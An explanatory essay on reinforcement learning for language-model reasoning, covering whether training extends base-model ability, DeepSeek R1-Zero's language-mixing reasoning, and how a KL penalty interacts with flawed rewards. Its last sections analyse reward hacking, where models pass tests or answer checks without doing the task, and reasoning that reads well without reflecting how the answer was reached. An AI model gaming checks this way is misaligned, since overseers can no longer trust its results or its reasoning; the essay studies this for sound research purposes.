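Training can lead a model to solve hard problems that the base model would almost never solve, by strengthening steps the base model already takes occasionally. Imagine a proof that needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes once in 1,000 attempts. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If a developer first trains the model on simpler problems that need only one of the steps, and each step's probability rises to 0.9, the model may complete the whole proof 81% of the time.

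*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result, and suggest better exploration and tasks with several rounds of feedback. The final stage of *DeepSeek-V3.2* ran for thousands of steps across many fields, so a result from 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems is weak evidence about systems of that kind. AlphaProof's 100 million machine-generated proofs are another reason not to treat the first few hundred steps as typical.

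The distinction between sharpening and new ability is a matter of degree, because a base model gives almost every text some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would form a correct solution after enough attempts. The practical question is whether tuning lets a model reach a solution in a feasible number of attempts.

Whether or not reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, the pretrained distribution remains valuable as a starting point. If it does, the base model determines which solutions a developer can get, and the way to extend that range is to improve the base model or train on another model's work. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. But that model improved by moving toward a better source, so the result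 doesn't support staying close to the original distribution.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

A check on the final answer does not reward a model for making its reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the result in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero became strong at reasoning, but its text was often hard to read and mixed several languages.

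For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. Lambert describes a later stage of supervised training on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning.

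*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the added reward slightly lowered the model's performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable text. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 82% of the time when it mixes two languages equally and 80% of the time when it uses only the user's language. A reward for correctness alone favours mixing. If the developer adds up to 0.1 points in proportion to the share of text in the user's language, the average reward is 0.87 for mixing and 0.90 for using one language, so training favours reasoning the user can read even though the model is right slightly less often.

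This is close to what Christiano and Kirk had recommended. DeepSeek identified a property it wanted, consistent language, and rewarded it, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* still includes a reward for it. But the examples also mattered, because being readable involves much more than using one language, and people's writing shows what readable reasoning looks like without anyone having to define it.

R1-Zero is not clear evidence that distance from the base model makes reasoning unreadable. DeepSeek links the model's language mixing to the base model's multilingual training data, mainly English and Chinese, so the pretrained distribution may have caused part of the problem. Hu and colleagues list DeepSeek's original recipe among those that used KL regularisation. If they are right, the penalty did not prevent the problem at the strength DeepSeek chose. R1 differs from R1-Zero in its examples, rewards and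 training stages, so nobody can tell from comparing them how much of the improvement came from staying closer to human text.

Readability is especially important to people who want to oversee a model by reading its reasoning, but they also need that reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. A reward for keeping to one language makes the text easier to follow but doesn't ensure this. Closeness to human writing doesn't ensure it either, since people also write tidy justifications for conclusions they reached in some other way.

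### Passing a check without doing the task

Developers moved to verifiable rewards partly because a model trained hard enough will exploit a learned reward model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek gave this as its reason for training R1-Zero without one. Hu and colleagues reduced their reward to a single check on the answer because they thought more complicated rewards left more room for exploitation.

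A simple check can still reward a bad solution. When Yue and colleagues read the tuned model's correct answers to six of the hardest AIME problems, they found sound reasoning for only four, but a check on the final number would have rewarded all six. *DAPO* rewrites its training questions so that every answer is a whole number, which makes the check more reliable but doesn't stop a lucky guess from passing. In programming, a model may write code that passes the tests without doing the task.

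Whether closeness helps depends on how common honest success is in the reference model. Suppose that, on an easy task, the reference model solves the problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and exploits a flaw in the tests once in 10,000. Conditioning on passing keeps this ratio, so 91% of the tuned model's successes are honest. On a harder task, the reference model might solve the problem honestly only once in a million attempts but still exploit the flaw once in 10,000. In that case, 99% of the tuned model's successes are exploits.

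The penalty doesn't change these proportions, because both kinds of success earn the same reward. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would pass the harder test about 69% of the time, and 99% of those passes would still be exploits. A stronger penalty would reduce exploits, but it would reduce honest solutions by the same proportion. To favour honest solutions, the developer has to repair the test or add other evidence of how the model passed it.

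When a heavily trained model cheats on a test, that alone doesn't show that it moved too far from its pretrained distribution. The reward was faulty, the task may have been too hard to solve honestly, and the pretrained model had learned from people who also cheat on tests. A weaker penalty also tends to come with more training, longer tasks and access to more tools, each of which gives a model more opportunities to cheat. To separate these causes, developers would have to train copies of one model on the same flawed tests with different values of β, then compare how often the copies cheat at equal rates of honest success.
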